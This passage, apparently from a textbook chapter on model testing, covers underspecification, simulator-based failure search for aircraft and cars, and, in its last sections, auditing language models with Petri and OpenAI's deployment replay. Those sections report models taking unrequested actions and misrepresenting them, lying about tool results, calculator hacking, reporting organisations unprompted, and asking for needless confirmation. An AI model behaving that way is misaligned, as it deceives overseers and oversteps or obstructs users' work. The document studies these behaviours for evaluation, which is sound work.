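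Some of the shipping study's own results support this. The official speed relation performed poorly on the slowest and fastest dry bulk carriers, and statistical tests rejected the constraint on the efficiency curve for both types of ship. When the researchers allowed for waves, the constrained regression's response to slowing down fell to about a third. The machine-learning models may therefore be less wrong than their distance from the benchmark suggests, although a response of practically zero is hard to believe for a ship moving through water.

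A disagreement with a benchmark shows that at least one of the two models is wrong, and the tester needs other evidence to decide which. It often helps to ask how wrong the benchmark would have to be to change the decision. Suppose fuel per day rises with speed to the power $n$. Slowing down by 10% then saves $1-0.9^{\,n-1}$ of the fuel for a voyage, which is 19% for $n=3$, 10% for $n=2$ and nothing for $n=1$. The ship in the example breaks even at a saving of 11%, or $n\approx2.1$. The tester then only has to show that the true exponent is above 2.1, rather than defend an exact cube law, and a few trial voyages at reduced speed might be enough to settle that.

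### Disagreement among equally accurate models

Often no benchmark exists. The tester can then train several models that score equally well on the held-out test and compare their predictions for the scenario. If one version of the demand model predicts that demand will fall by 5% during a gas shortage and another predicts that it will rise by 20%, their held-out scores are no reason to believe either prediction.

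*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) made underspecification a standard concern. A training process is underspecified if it can return many models with practically the same held-out performance. Arbitrary choices, such as the random numbers used to start training, determine which model the engineer gets, and the models may behave very differently on data unlike the held-out data.

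Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate $\beta$ and the number of days $D$ for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, cases grow at a rate of about $\beta-1/D$, so the data determine only that difference. With $\beta=0.7$ and $D=2$, the growth rate is 0.2 a day. With $\beta=0.25$ and $D=20$, it is also 0.2. If nearly everybody is susceptible at the start, the share of the population infected at the peak is

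$$1-\frac{1+\ln(\beta D)}{\beta D},$$

which is 4.5% in the first case and 48% in the second. Early case counts cannot distinguish the two, and a fitting program will return whichever is closer to its starting values.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier, ResNet-50, that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Accuracy on the standard test set averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same photographs, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on the standard test did not help predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

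Other applications gave similar results. Ten copies of a model that detects eye disease varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. The researchers also built 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes, each using a different selection from groups of closely related genetic variants. The models did about equally well on British people, but their ranking on that group had a correlation of only 0.135 with their ranking on people of other backgrounds.

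The tester can train perhaps ten copies of the model with different random numbers, confirm that their held-out scores are nearly equal, and compare their spread on the scenario with their spread on ordinary data. Some methods, such as least-squares regression, return the same model every time, so the tester has to vary another arbitrary choice, as in the genetic study. D'Amour and colleagues describe small changes like these as a conservative check, because they reveal only some of the models that would fit equally well.

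Variation between copies also matters when an engineer compares two designs. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) notes that two copies of the same medical-imaging model can differ by a statistically significant amount. Its simulations show how much more evidence an engineer therefore needs to claim that one design is better than another.

The level of agreement could help a tester choose between several candidate models when there are no labels for the new data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that ranking models by agreement closely matched ranking them by accuracy on unfamiliar data, with rank correlations of 0.926 on unusual renderings of everyday objects and 0.979 on microscope images of cells. But a good ranking does not show that the best model is accurate enough, or that any particular answer is right.

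### Shared errors

Suppose every model in a group of $m$ has the same error $b$, plus an individual error with variance $\sigma^2$ that is independent of the others. The spread of their predictions depends only on $\sigma$. The expected squared error of their average is

$$b^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

If ten demand models all repeat what they learned at the edge of the training range, their predictions for a very hot day might differ by only about 1% and still average about 9% too low. Training more copies would reduce the average's error from these individual differences, but not the 9% error that the models share.

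Copies of a model can often agree on a wrong answer. In D'Amour and colleagues' results, two copies of ResNet-50 disagreed on 50.9% of the images in ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and places, and so agreed on 49.1%. Their average accuracy was 25.9%, so both can have been right on at most 25.9% of the images. They therefore agreed on a wrong answer for at least 23.2% of the images, which is at least 47% of those on which they agreed.

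Models can share errors because they have the same form. Rocha and colleagues trained a group of ReLU networks on a curve that flattens with distance, then tested them beyond the range of the training data. The networks agreed closely but were badly wrong, because they all continued in nearly the same straight line. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that replace engineering simulations, also notes that ensemble members with highly correlated solutions give narrow uncertainty estimates even if their shared prediction is inaccurate.

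Models from different developers share errors too. On questions with three wrong options, two models that are both wrong would agree a third of the time if they chose at random. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they agreed substantially more often than that, and that more accurate models agreed more often still. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

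Dropping the cases with the most disagreement can still leave many invalid results. *Wrong Together* (2026) used a group of language models to simulate people's answers to questions. For estimated differences between answers, disagreement was a good warning sign, because an invalid estimate had more disagreement than a valid one about 87% of the time. But when the researchers kept only the 80% of estimates with the least disagreement, the invalid share of those their test could classify fell only from 63.7% to 54.8%.

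For this reason, it is better to compare models of different kinds than many copies of one. In the shipping study, comparing different kinds of machine-learning models would not have been enough. The researchers tried linear models, random forests and two kinds of boosted trees, and all of them predicted that slowing down would save little fuel. The researchers found disagreement only because they also included models built on the engineering equation.

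## Searching for failures with simulators

When a model controls a vehicle, some outcomes are easy to judge, because a collision is a failure whatever a benchmark model would have done. Finding the situations that lead to a collision is harder. Each event in a drive depends on how the car reacted to the last, so the tester needs a simulator that responds to the car. In one experiment in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the eight nearest vehicles each had 33 possible manoeuvres every tenth of a second, which makes about 1.4 trillion combinations for a single step. Hand-picked scenarios can cover very few of the possibilities, so testers write programs to search them.

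### Three aims

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks: finding any failure, finding the likeliest failure, and estimating how often failures occur. For all three, the tester first specifies a safety property $\psi$, such as "the car never hits anything". The search then chooses disturbances, events outside the tested system's control such as wind, sensor noise or another driver's steering. The simulator turns a sequence of disturbances $\mathbf{x}$ into a sequence of situations $f(\mathbf{x})$. A probability model $p(\mathbf{x})$, based on data or expert judgement, describes how often each sequence occurs in reality.

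Suppose an automatic brake takes five sensor readings as a car approaches a stopped lorry. Each reading has a 10% chance of missing the lorry, independently of the others, and the car crashes if three readings in a row miss. Of the 32 possible sequences, eight end in a crash.

| Aim | In symbols | Answer for the brake |
|---|---|---|
| Any failure | an $\mathbf{x}$ with $f(\mathbf{x})\notin\psi$ | For example, five misses (probability 0.00001) |
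| The likeliest failure | $\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} p(\mathbf{x})$ with $f(\mathbf{x})\notin\psi$ | Three misses in a row and two hits (0.00081 for each of three such sequences) |
| The failure probability | $P_{\text{fail}}=\Pr[f(\mathbf{x})\notin\psi]$ | 0.0028 |

A programmer can tell from five misses that the brake has a fault, but only one crash in 280 would happen that way, so the most likely failures are a better guide to what to repair first. Someone deciding whether to sell the brake needs to know the probability of failure.

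*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* warns that searches for single failures tend to converge on one, such as the most likely or the most severe, and leave the rest of the space unexplored. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) points out that estimating the failure probability can serve all three aims, because it also finds failures, from which the tester can pick the most likely.

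### From random inputs to directed search

In random testing, the tester draws disturbances from $p(\mathbf{x})$, runs the simulator and counts the failures. This requires no knowledge of the system's internals, and the share of runs that fail directly estimates the failure probability. For the brake, the first crash would take 357 runs on average. The tester can find crashes sooner by drawing from a harsher distribution. If each reading misses half the time, a quarter of the runs end in a crash, but that share no longer estimates how often the brake would fail on the road.

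A mature system may fail so rarely that random runs find nothing. An optimiser learns something from every run, because it measures how close the run came to failure. Take two aircraft that must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. If $d_h(t)$ and $d_v(t)$ are their separations at time $t$, a standard measure, called robustness, is

$$\rho=\min_t\,\max\left(d_h(t)-500,\;d_v(t)-100\right).$$

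Suppose the aircraft are 700 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet vertically at their closest approach, so $\rho=200$. The program changes the disturbances slightly, perhaps by making one pilot turn earlier, and keeps the change if $\rho$ falls. Once $\rho$ is below zero, the program has found a failure.

The choice of measure matters because, as Corso and colleagues note, robustness can change abruptly and quantities with large values can dominate it. Horizontal distance would dominate here, but dividing each separation by its limit puts the two on the same scale. The program can also get stuck where every small change makes the encounter safer, even though a collision exists elsewhere, so it helps to restart from several points.

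### Adaptive stress testing

An optimiser that may choose any disturbance will often find a failure of no practical interest. As Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) point out in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, an oncoming car can always swerve into the lane at the last moment, and the tested car could not avoid it. Their method looks for the likeliest sequence of disturbances that ends in failure:

$$\max_{x_0,\dots,x_{T-1}}\ \prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(x_t\mid s_t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_T\in E,$$

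where $s_t$ is the situation at time $t$, $T$ is the end of the run and $E$ is the set of failures.

A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error to earn a high total reward, chooses the disturbances. At each step its reward is $\log p(x_t\mid s_t)$. At the end it receives a fixed bonus if there was a failure, or $-d$ if there was none, where $d$ is the smallest distance between the aircraft. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the most likely failure earns the highest total, as long as the bonus is large enough that a likely near miss never scores higher than an unlikely failure.

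Lee and colleagues tested a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The disturbances were the pilots' manoeuvres. The following iteration uses Lee and colleagues' settings but invented rewards. Suppose the program has simulated an encounter five times and tried two opening manoeuvres, A three times with an average total reward of −400, and B once with a total reward of −440.

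1. The program returns to the start of the encounter and checks whether to try a new opening. It allows itself $0.5N^{0.85}$ openings after $N$ simulations. With $N=5$ this is 1.96, and it already has two, so it must choose between them.
2. It adds a bonus of $100\sqrt{\ln N/n}$ to each average, where $n$ is the number of times it has tried that opening. The scores are −327 for A and −313 for B, so it chooses B, which it knows less about.
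3. It has not yet tried any continuation of B, so it draws one at random from the model of pilot behaviour and adds the resulting situation to its records.
4. It draws all the remaining manoeuvres at random until the encounter ends. Suppose the aircraft pass 350 feet apart and the logarithms add up to −40, for a total of −390.
5. It updates the average for B to −415. If −390 is the best total so far, it saves the whole sequence.

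Lee and colleagues ran 2,000 iterations of the search for each of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In 18 encounters, the search found a way for the aircraft to come within the 500-foot and 100-foot limits. The starting positions were likely to lead to trouble, so this result does not estimate how often that happens in flight. In a separate comparison with equal computing time, plain random sampling found no such case. In one typical failure, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction to climb, so the pilot began climbing from below the other aircraft.

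With three aircraft, the search found 25 failures in 100 encounters. In some of these failures, all three aircraft received the same instruction, a weakness that the developers already knew about and were working on. Lee and colleagues also searched for cases where ACAS X failed but the older system, TCAS, did not. Of 27,000 saved sequences, 28 met this condition, compared with 39 in the reverse search. ACAS X also did better than TCAS in random simulations of other encounters, some with millions of runs, reducing the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54%.

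When a search finds no failure, the tester cannot tell whether no failure is reachable or the program missed one. The ranking of failures also depends on the probability model. Some of the failures involved sudden manoeuvres that Lee and colleagues consider even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out an earlier warning of nearby traffic that real pilots get.

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) applied the method to driving. It used a neural network to choose the disturbances. This took less computation than a search using the tree of recorded situations, and found failures that were more likely to occur.

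### The arithmetic of rare failures

A tester who wants to know how often a system fails can learn something even from runs without any failures. If the failure probability is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest $p$ that is still reasonably compatible with the result:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

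After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound is therefore about 0.3%.

This bound holds only if the runs are independent draws from the conditions of interest. A thousand slight variations of one scenario are closer to a single test. The bound does not apply to the 2,000 iterations of a directed search, because each iteration depends on the ones before it. If the engineers change the software, strictly speaking, the count of runs starts again.

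The test is also hard for a good system to pass. Feng and colleagues put the crash rate of average US drivers at 1.9 per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that an automated car does better, testers need it to drive about 1.6 million miles without a crash. A car as safe as the average driver would have a 5% chance of doing so, and a car twice as safe would have a 22% chance.

Estimating the failure probability takes many more runs than bounding it. With plain sampling, the standard error relative to $p$ is

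$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{np}},$$

and $np$ is the expected number of failures. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes 100 million runs if the probability is one in a million. At one second per run, that is more than three years on one computer. A 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 10% needs almost four times as many runs.

### Importance sampling

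Importance sampling reduces the number of runs by making failures common in the simulator and correcting for this afterwards. The tester draws the disturbances from a harsher distribution $q$ and weights each failure by how much likelier it is under $p$ than under $q$:

$$\hat P_{\text{fail}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[f(\mathbf{x}_i)\notin\psi\right]\frac{p(\mathbf{x}_i)}{q(\mathbf{x}_i)},\qquad \mathbf{x}_i\sim q .$$

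If each brake reading misses with probability 0.5 instead of 0.1, a crash with three misses and two hits gets a weight of $0.2^3\times1.8^2=0.0259$. There are three such crash sequences, four with four misses (weight 0.0029 each) and one with five (0.0003). All 32 sequences are equally likely under $q$, so the expected estimate is the sum of the eight weights divided by 32, which is 0.0028, the true value. A relative error of 10% takes about 720 runs, compared with 35,600 for plain sampling.

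The method becomes unreliable if $q$ makes some kinds of failure too rare. Suppose an earlier search found only the crash in which the first three readings miss, so the tester sets the chance of a miss to 50% for the first three readings and 0.1% for the last two. The estimate is still correct on average over many studies. But in about two thirds of studies with 1,000 runs, the only crashes would be ones where the first three readings miss and the last two don't. The estimate would then be about 0.0008, less than a third of the true value, with a reported standard error of less than 10%. These crashes would all have the same weight, so nothing in the output would look suspicious. In about 12% of studies, at least one run would miss only the middle three readings. Such a run has a weight of 6.5, so it alone would raise the estimate by 0.0065.

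Owen (2013) warns in *Importance Sampling* that the estimate can have infinite variance even where plain sampling would not. One safeguard is to draw some of the runs from $p$ itself. If a tenth of them come from $p$, no weight can exceed 10, which keeps the variance finite. However, a small study can still miss a rare kind of failure.

### Accelerated driving tests

Feng and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole traffic scenes. They built simulated traffic from recordings of ordinary driving, then trained a neural network to decide when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous manoeuvre, and with what probability. The other vehicles drove normally. Since almost every moment of driving is uneventful, they trained the network only on moments when a crash was possible within about a second. In a preliminary experiment, where the only goal was to cause crashes, this removed 99.3% of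 the time steps. A network trained on all the steps made no progress.

The main simulation used 400-metre tests on a two-lane highway. Feng and colleagues counted how many tests each method needed to bring the 90% confidence interval within 30% of the estimated crash rate. Plain sampling needs about $30/p$ tests, where $p$ is the crash rate per test. At the measured rate of $1.58\times10^{-7}$, that is 190 million. The trained traffic needed 91,000 on average, about 2,100 times fewer. It caused a crash in 0.32% of tests, so the average crash counted for about one twenty-thousandth of a crash in normal traffic. If every crash had carried the same weight, about 9,300 tests would have been enough, so the variation in weights increased the number of tests roughly tenfold.

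Feng and colleagues checked the weighted results against more than 200 million tests in normal traffic, and the crash rates agreed, overall and for each type of crash. This check matters because a variant of their method failed it. In that variant, the network learned from the traffic it was controlling. Crashes became more frequent during training, which looked like progress, but the estimated crash rate was too low.

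They then put a real car on two test tracks, surrounded by virtual traffic. The estimates reached the same precision after 156 and 117 tests, while plain sampling would have needed more than 20 million. Nobody could drive that many tests to check the result, so confidence in the track estimates depends on the agreement in simulation. The method estimates crash rates only for the conditions in the traffic model. Feng and colleagues varied the vehicles and the roads, but not the weather.

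### Generated driving scenarios

Recent work uses generative models, which produce new traffic scenes resembling recorded ones, and guides them towards dangerous scenes. A high number of collisions is easy to produce and is little evidence of faults in the driving software, because some collisions are unavoidable. A car travelling at 15 metres per second needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking, so if a scenario puts a stationary vehicle 5 metres ahead and leaves no room to swerve, the car will hit it however good the software is.

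*SaFeR* (2026) therefore scores its generated scenarios twice. In the first test, the tested car repeats its recorded path without reacting, and the collision rate shows whether the other vehicle creates a real conflict. In the second, driving software controls the car, and the solution rate is the share of scenarios it survives. A good generator should score high on both. However, the solution rate depends on the software chosen, because one program may survive a scenario that another does not.

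Generated traffic can also be dangerous in ways that real traffic is not. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) finds biases in the behaviour, motion and mix of situations in existing simulations. Its method, CrashSim, looks up real crashes that resemble the current scene and uses them to guide the simulated drivers. *CrashDojo* (2026) uses accidents to build learned simulators that test driving software.

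Scenarios based on real crashes are more believable, but they have the same gaps as crash records, which contain few accidents of a kind that only automated cars would have. Also, without weights like those of Feng and colleagues, the share of generated scenarios that end in a crash cannot be used to estimate the crash rate on the road.

### When the simulator is wrong

All of these methods measure failures in the simulator. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, distinguish two consequences of simulator error. A simulator that is easier than reality hides real failures and so creates false confidence. A simulator can also produce failures that would never happen on the road, and engineers then waste time on these false alarms.

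*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) warns that even minor inaccuracies in a simulation can change its results significantly. In the brake example, if the simulated sensor misses 5% of the time instead of 10%, the failure probability drops from 0.0028 to 0.00036, almost eight times lower, because a crash requires several misses together. Wrongly assuming that misses are independent can cause a larger error. If each miss in fog gives the next reading a 50% chance of missing, the chance that the first three readings all miss is 0.025 instead of 0.001. Running more simulations would not reveal either error.

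Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, compared simulated and real outcomes for a small model car. They tested a neural network that steers directly from camera images and a system with separate parts for detecting obstacles with a depth sensor, planning a path and steering. Each system drove matching courses in a simulator and in a real room. The researchers also used mixed reality, in which the real car drove in the room while they inserted virtual objects into its sensor data. The table gives the number of failed runs.

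| System and course | Simulator | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera network, obstacles near a bend | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Separate parts, obstacles near a bend | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Camera network, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Separate parts, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The simulator produced false alarms and also missed real failures, even for the same network. Researchers had trained the network on real images from the first room. Its five simulated failures in that room were false alarms, probably because the simulator's artificial images were unfamiliar input. In the other room, the real background caused errors that the simulator did not reproduce.

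Lambertenghi and colleagues traced the second system's failures to faulty obstacle detection, which the simulator's clean sensor data had hidden. When they gave the planner the exact positions of the obstacles, all eight runs succeeded, in the simulator and in reality. The simulated car's movements were also inaccurate. At the same throttle it travelled 30% further than the real one, and its left turns were much too tight. But with exact obstacle positions the simulated and real paths were only 0.25 metres apart, so these errors mattered less here than the sensor data. With only eight runs, the absence of failures is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, by the exact version of the $3/n$ calculation.

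Results with a full-size car were more encouraging. In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) simulated a car turning right as a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. They varied when the pedestrian started, how far the pedestrian walked before hesitating and how long the pause lasted. They then repeated selected cases on a test track with a dummy. Five of the eight track runs of cases that were unsafe in the simulator were also unsafe on the track, including one collision. Of the cases that were safe in the simulator, 93.3% were safe on the track. The study covered one traffic situation in a carefully measured simulated copy of one track, so the agreement may not hold elsewhere.

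Fremont and colleagues were right to repeat safe simulated cases on the track as well as unsafe ones. A tester who repeats only the simulated failures can find false alarms, but will miss any case that was safe in simulation and fails on the track.

Running the same test in several simulators is cheaper. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as a true defect only if it occurs in all three of its simulators, which should remove many false alarms. But simulators can share errors, as groups of models do. If the sensor data in all three is unrealistically clean, none will produce the failures that Lambertenghi and colleagues saw in the real room. The rule may also discard a real defect that only the most accurate simulator reproduces.

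The accuracy a simulator needs depends on what the tester wants to learn. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator good enough for testing planning or control may be unsuitable for testing perception, because light, shadows and reflections are costly or difficult to reproduce. Mixed reality avoids much of this problem, but it needs a real car and runs no faster than real time, so a tester cannot use it for millions of random runs. Feng and colleagues reduced the number of runs to a few hundred by combining mixed reality with importance sampling on their tracks.

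## Testing language models and agents in constructed and replayed situations

A driving simulator works because engineers can list what another vehicle might do and estimate how often it happens. Nobody has a comparable list of the texts a language model might receive. The training data run to trillions of words and developers often keep them secret, so an outside tester cannot measure how far a scenario lies from them. Withholding one kind of situation and retraining a large model would usually cost too much. Testers therefore change the wording, format or circumstances of a task, without first mapping what the training data cover, and check whether the response changes when, and only when, it should.

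### Wording and format

Many tests of language models put a few solved examples before the question. In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) changed only the character that separates these examples, trying 30 different ones. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, the gap between the best and worst character was 18.3 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 23.5 for Qwen2.5-7B and 29.4 for Gemma-2-9B. The choice of character could put any of these models at the top of the ranking. A Llama model almost nine times larger scored higher but was no less sensitive to the separator. Telling the model which character separates the examples raised Qwen's score by 14.2 points.

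GPT-4o's score ranged from 33.0% to 78.6% depending on the character, but most characters lowered the score far less than the worst one, a question mark. The average was 69.3% with a standard deviation of 8.8 points, and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. The gap between the best and worst scores tends to grow with the number of variants, so a test report should give that number along with the average and the standard deviation.

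These models date from 2024, and older ones had the same weakness. Su and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which small changes to a prompt shifted performance by up to 30%, and a later study in which formatting alone shifted it by up to 76 points on some tasks.

An average score can also hide the effect of wording. Suppose wording A gets question 1 right and question 2 wrong, and wording B does the reverse. Both score 50%, so the wording appears not to matter, although it determines whether each answer is right. This is an interaction, like the product term that one-at-a-time tests missed in the worked example. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, Sadrieh (2026) tested four models and found that the interaction between wording and example made up 54% of the variability for individual examples. On two of the tasks it was more than 70%. A single wording was rarely the best or the worst throughout,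 so a tester cannot solve the problem by finding one good prompt. It is better to run each important scenario in several wordings and report the share of wordings in which the model fails.

Repeating one prompt is a poor substitute for varying its wording. In *When Stability Fails* (2026), models had to choose 20 genes from the same experimental data. Some models returned nearly the same list each time the prompt was repeated, but for some models a slight change in wording produced a list with hardly any genes in common.

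*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) connects this to ordinary local analysis. A language model converts a prompt into a list of numbers, $x$, and for a small change to $x'$ the output changes by approximately

$$f(x')-f(x)\approx\nabla f(x)^{\top}(x'-x).$$

Two prompts that mean the same to a reader may produce different outputs, either because the model represents them with quite different numbers or because small differences in those numbers change the output a lot.

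*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) describes two measures that supplement accuracy. Sensitivity is how much a model's predictions change when the input is reworded, and testers can measure it without knowing the right answers. Consistency is how similarly the model treats examples of the same class across rewordings.

For every edit, the tester needs an expected relation that states which response is correct, because some edits should change the answer. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that trivial changes, such as new labels for the answer options, can alter a model's answers more than 70% of the time. It also reports failures on stories about false beliefs after an opaque container was replaced with a transparent one. A character who can see into the container should no longer be wrong about what it holds, so a model that repeats its old answer fails this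 test.

### Constructed scenarios

A model that works as an agent can send emails or run programs over many steps. To test it, one needs a situation that reacts to what it does, and building such situations by hand is slow. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, an open-source tool that hands most of the work to other language models. A test runs as follows:

1. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction". One of them tells the tester to play a user at the start of a manic episode and find out whether the model will support the user's destructive plans.
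2. A language model called the auditor plans the scenario. It writes the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions that a model normally gets from the developer of an application, and invents tools for the tested model.
3. The auditor sends messages as the user. When the tested model uses a tool, for instance to search an inbox, the auditor makes up the result.
4. The auditor can go back to an earlier point and try a different approach.
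5. Another language model, the judge, scores the transcript for deception, flattery and other faults. Researchers then read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The first release of Petri included results for 14 models on 111 seed instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) raised the number to 181 and used two auditors and three judges, which gave 362 transcripts and 1,086 sets of scores per model. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 had the best results at that time. Grok 4 repeatedly took actions that nobody had requested and then misrepresented them when questioned. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5 and has handed the tool's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit.

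Anthropic used Petri to run a sensitivity analysis of when models report wrongdoing. The researchers placed models in fictional organisations, gave them routine jobs such as summarising documents, and hid evidence of wrongdoing deep in the files. They then varied one circumstance at a time. Models tried to report the wrongdoing less often when the system prompt gave them less freedom to act, when the leadership was not complicit, and when the wrongdoing was less serious. Without the freedom to act, GPT-5's score fell from about 0.25 to below 0.05. Some models tried to report an organisation for dumping clean water into the ocean or putting sugar in candy, so they may have been responding more to the pattern of a whistleblowing story than to any harm. Because each variant removed only one circumstance from the full scenario, the experiment does not show which combinations of two would be enough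 to trigger a report.

The scores depend on the mix of instructions in the test, so they do not estimate how often a model misbehaves in use. Suppose 20 of the 181 instructions give a model an opportunity to leak documents, and it does so in half of them. Its rate is 10 out of 181, or 5.5%. If a researcher adds 20 more instructions of this kind and the model again leaks documents in half of them, the same model's rate rises to about 10%. Anthropic therefore advises reading the scores as comparisons between models.

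### Errors by the grader

Petri's judges often use the same underlying models as the systems under test, and SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that they may inherit biases, such as penalising ambiguous answers too heavily. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) checked one of the scores by having one of the researchers read 65 transcripts and rate, from 1 to 10, how clearly the tested model had said that it was in a test.

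| Judge | Rank correlation with the human ratings | Average difference from them |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, one score per call | 0.82 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 5, all scores in one call | 0.76 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.5, all scores in one call | 0.49 | −2.5 |
| GPT-5.4, all scores in one call | 0.16 | −2.8 |

By default, Petri asks for all the scores, about forty, in one call. Asking for one score per call removed most of the bias with Opus 5, while the two older models missed much of what the reader saw. The researchers settled on averaging the scores from Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with one score per call. This average still differed from the human rating by 1.45 points on a typical transcript, so a mean over many transcripts is more trustworthy than the score for a single one.

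At least one judge had already flagged each of the 65 transcripts, so the comparison cannot reveal cases that every judge missed. Ahlqvist and colleagues did not check the misbehaviour scores against human ratings, and the judges disagree badly on some of these scores. One records whether a model put a user's wishes above the rules in its system prompt. On one set of Claude Opus 4.8 transcripts, Opus 5 never gave more than 4 on this score, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave 5 or more 17 times. A tester who relies on such scores should also have people grade a random sample that includes transcripts no judge has flagged.

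### Replaying real conversations

In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that starts from situations real users have created. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. **Sample.** Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
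2. **Replay.** Let the new model write the next reply.
3. **Audit.** Search the replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. **Forecast.** Fix the list and the grader's instructions. The share of replies in each category is the forecast for the new model.
5. **Check.** After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and the sample left out business customers and conversations with attached files. The 20 categories included hateful content, help with violent crime, invented tool results and false claims to have finished a task.

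OpenAI's usual test consists of "challenging prompts", real prompts selected because they had made earlier models misbehave. It covers nine of the categories, which gives 27 comparisons over three releases. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13, and the challenging prompts did so in 7. Over all 27 comparisons, replay was correct in 20 and the challenging prompts in 16.

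Three of the prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model failed any of the selected prompts, so the test could not indicate a direction. Without extremism, replay is right in 9 cases out of ten and the prompts in 7. Replay therefore has a clear advantage where a set of difficult prompts has stopped producing failures, but there is little evidence of one elsewhere.

Replay also forecasts actual rates. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7. These are some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

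| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating made-up facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The forecast for lying about tools was excellent. Nobody who had simply assumed that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have expected that rate to triple. But over all 20 categories, replay did no better than this simple assumption. Williams and colleagues scored a forecast $p$ against an observed rate $\theta$ with the penalty

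$$-\theta\ln p-(1-\theta)\ln(1-p),$$

which is smallest on average when $p$ equals the true rate. Replay had the lower penalty in 11 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher, and the test for an improvement gave $p=0.66$, which is no evidence of one. The penalty gives common behaviours the most weight, so a few categories largely determine the average. Replay lost heavily on made-up facts and calculator hacking and gained almost as heavily on lying about tools. Without calculator hacking the two methods would have been nearly level.

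In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay was closer than a forecast of no change in eight. In the other nine, it was closer in three. The first result is weaker support for replay than it may seem, because the researchers selected those 11 categories for having changed, so a forecast of no change is bound to be wrong by at least that factor in each. Nobody knows before release which categories will change that much.

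The researchers registered their forecasts in advance, which makes the failures easier to trust than the successes. They revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4 came out but before looking at the results. They later found that they had entered the old rate for made-up facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which had made replay look better than the simple assumption.

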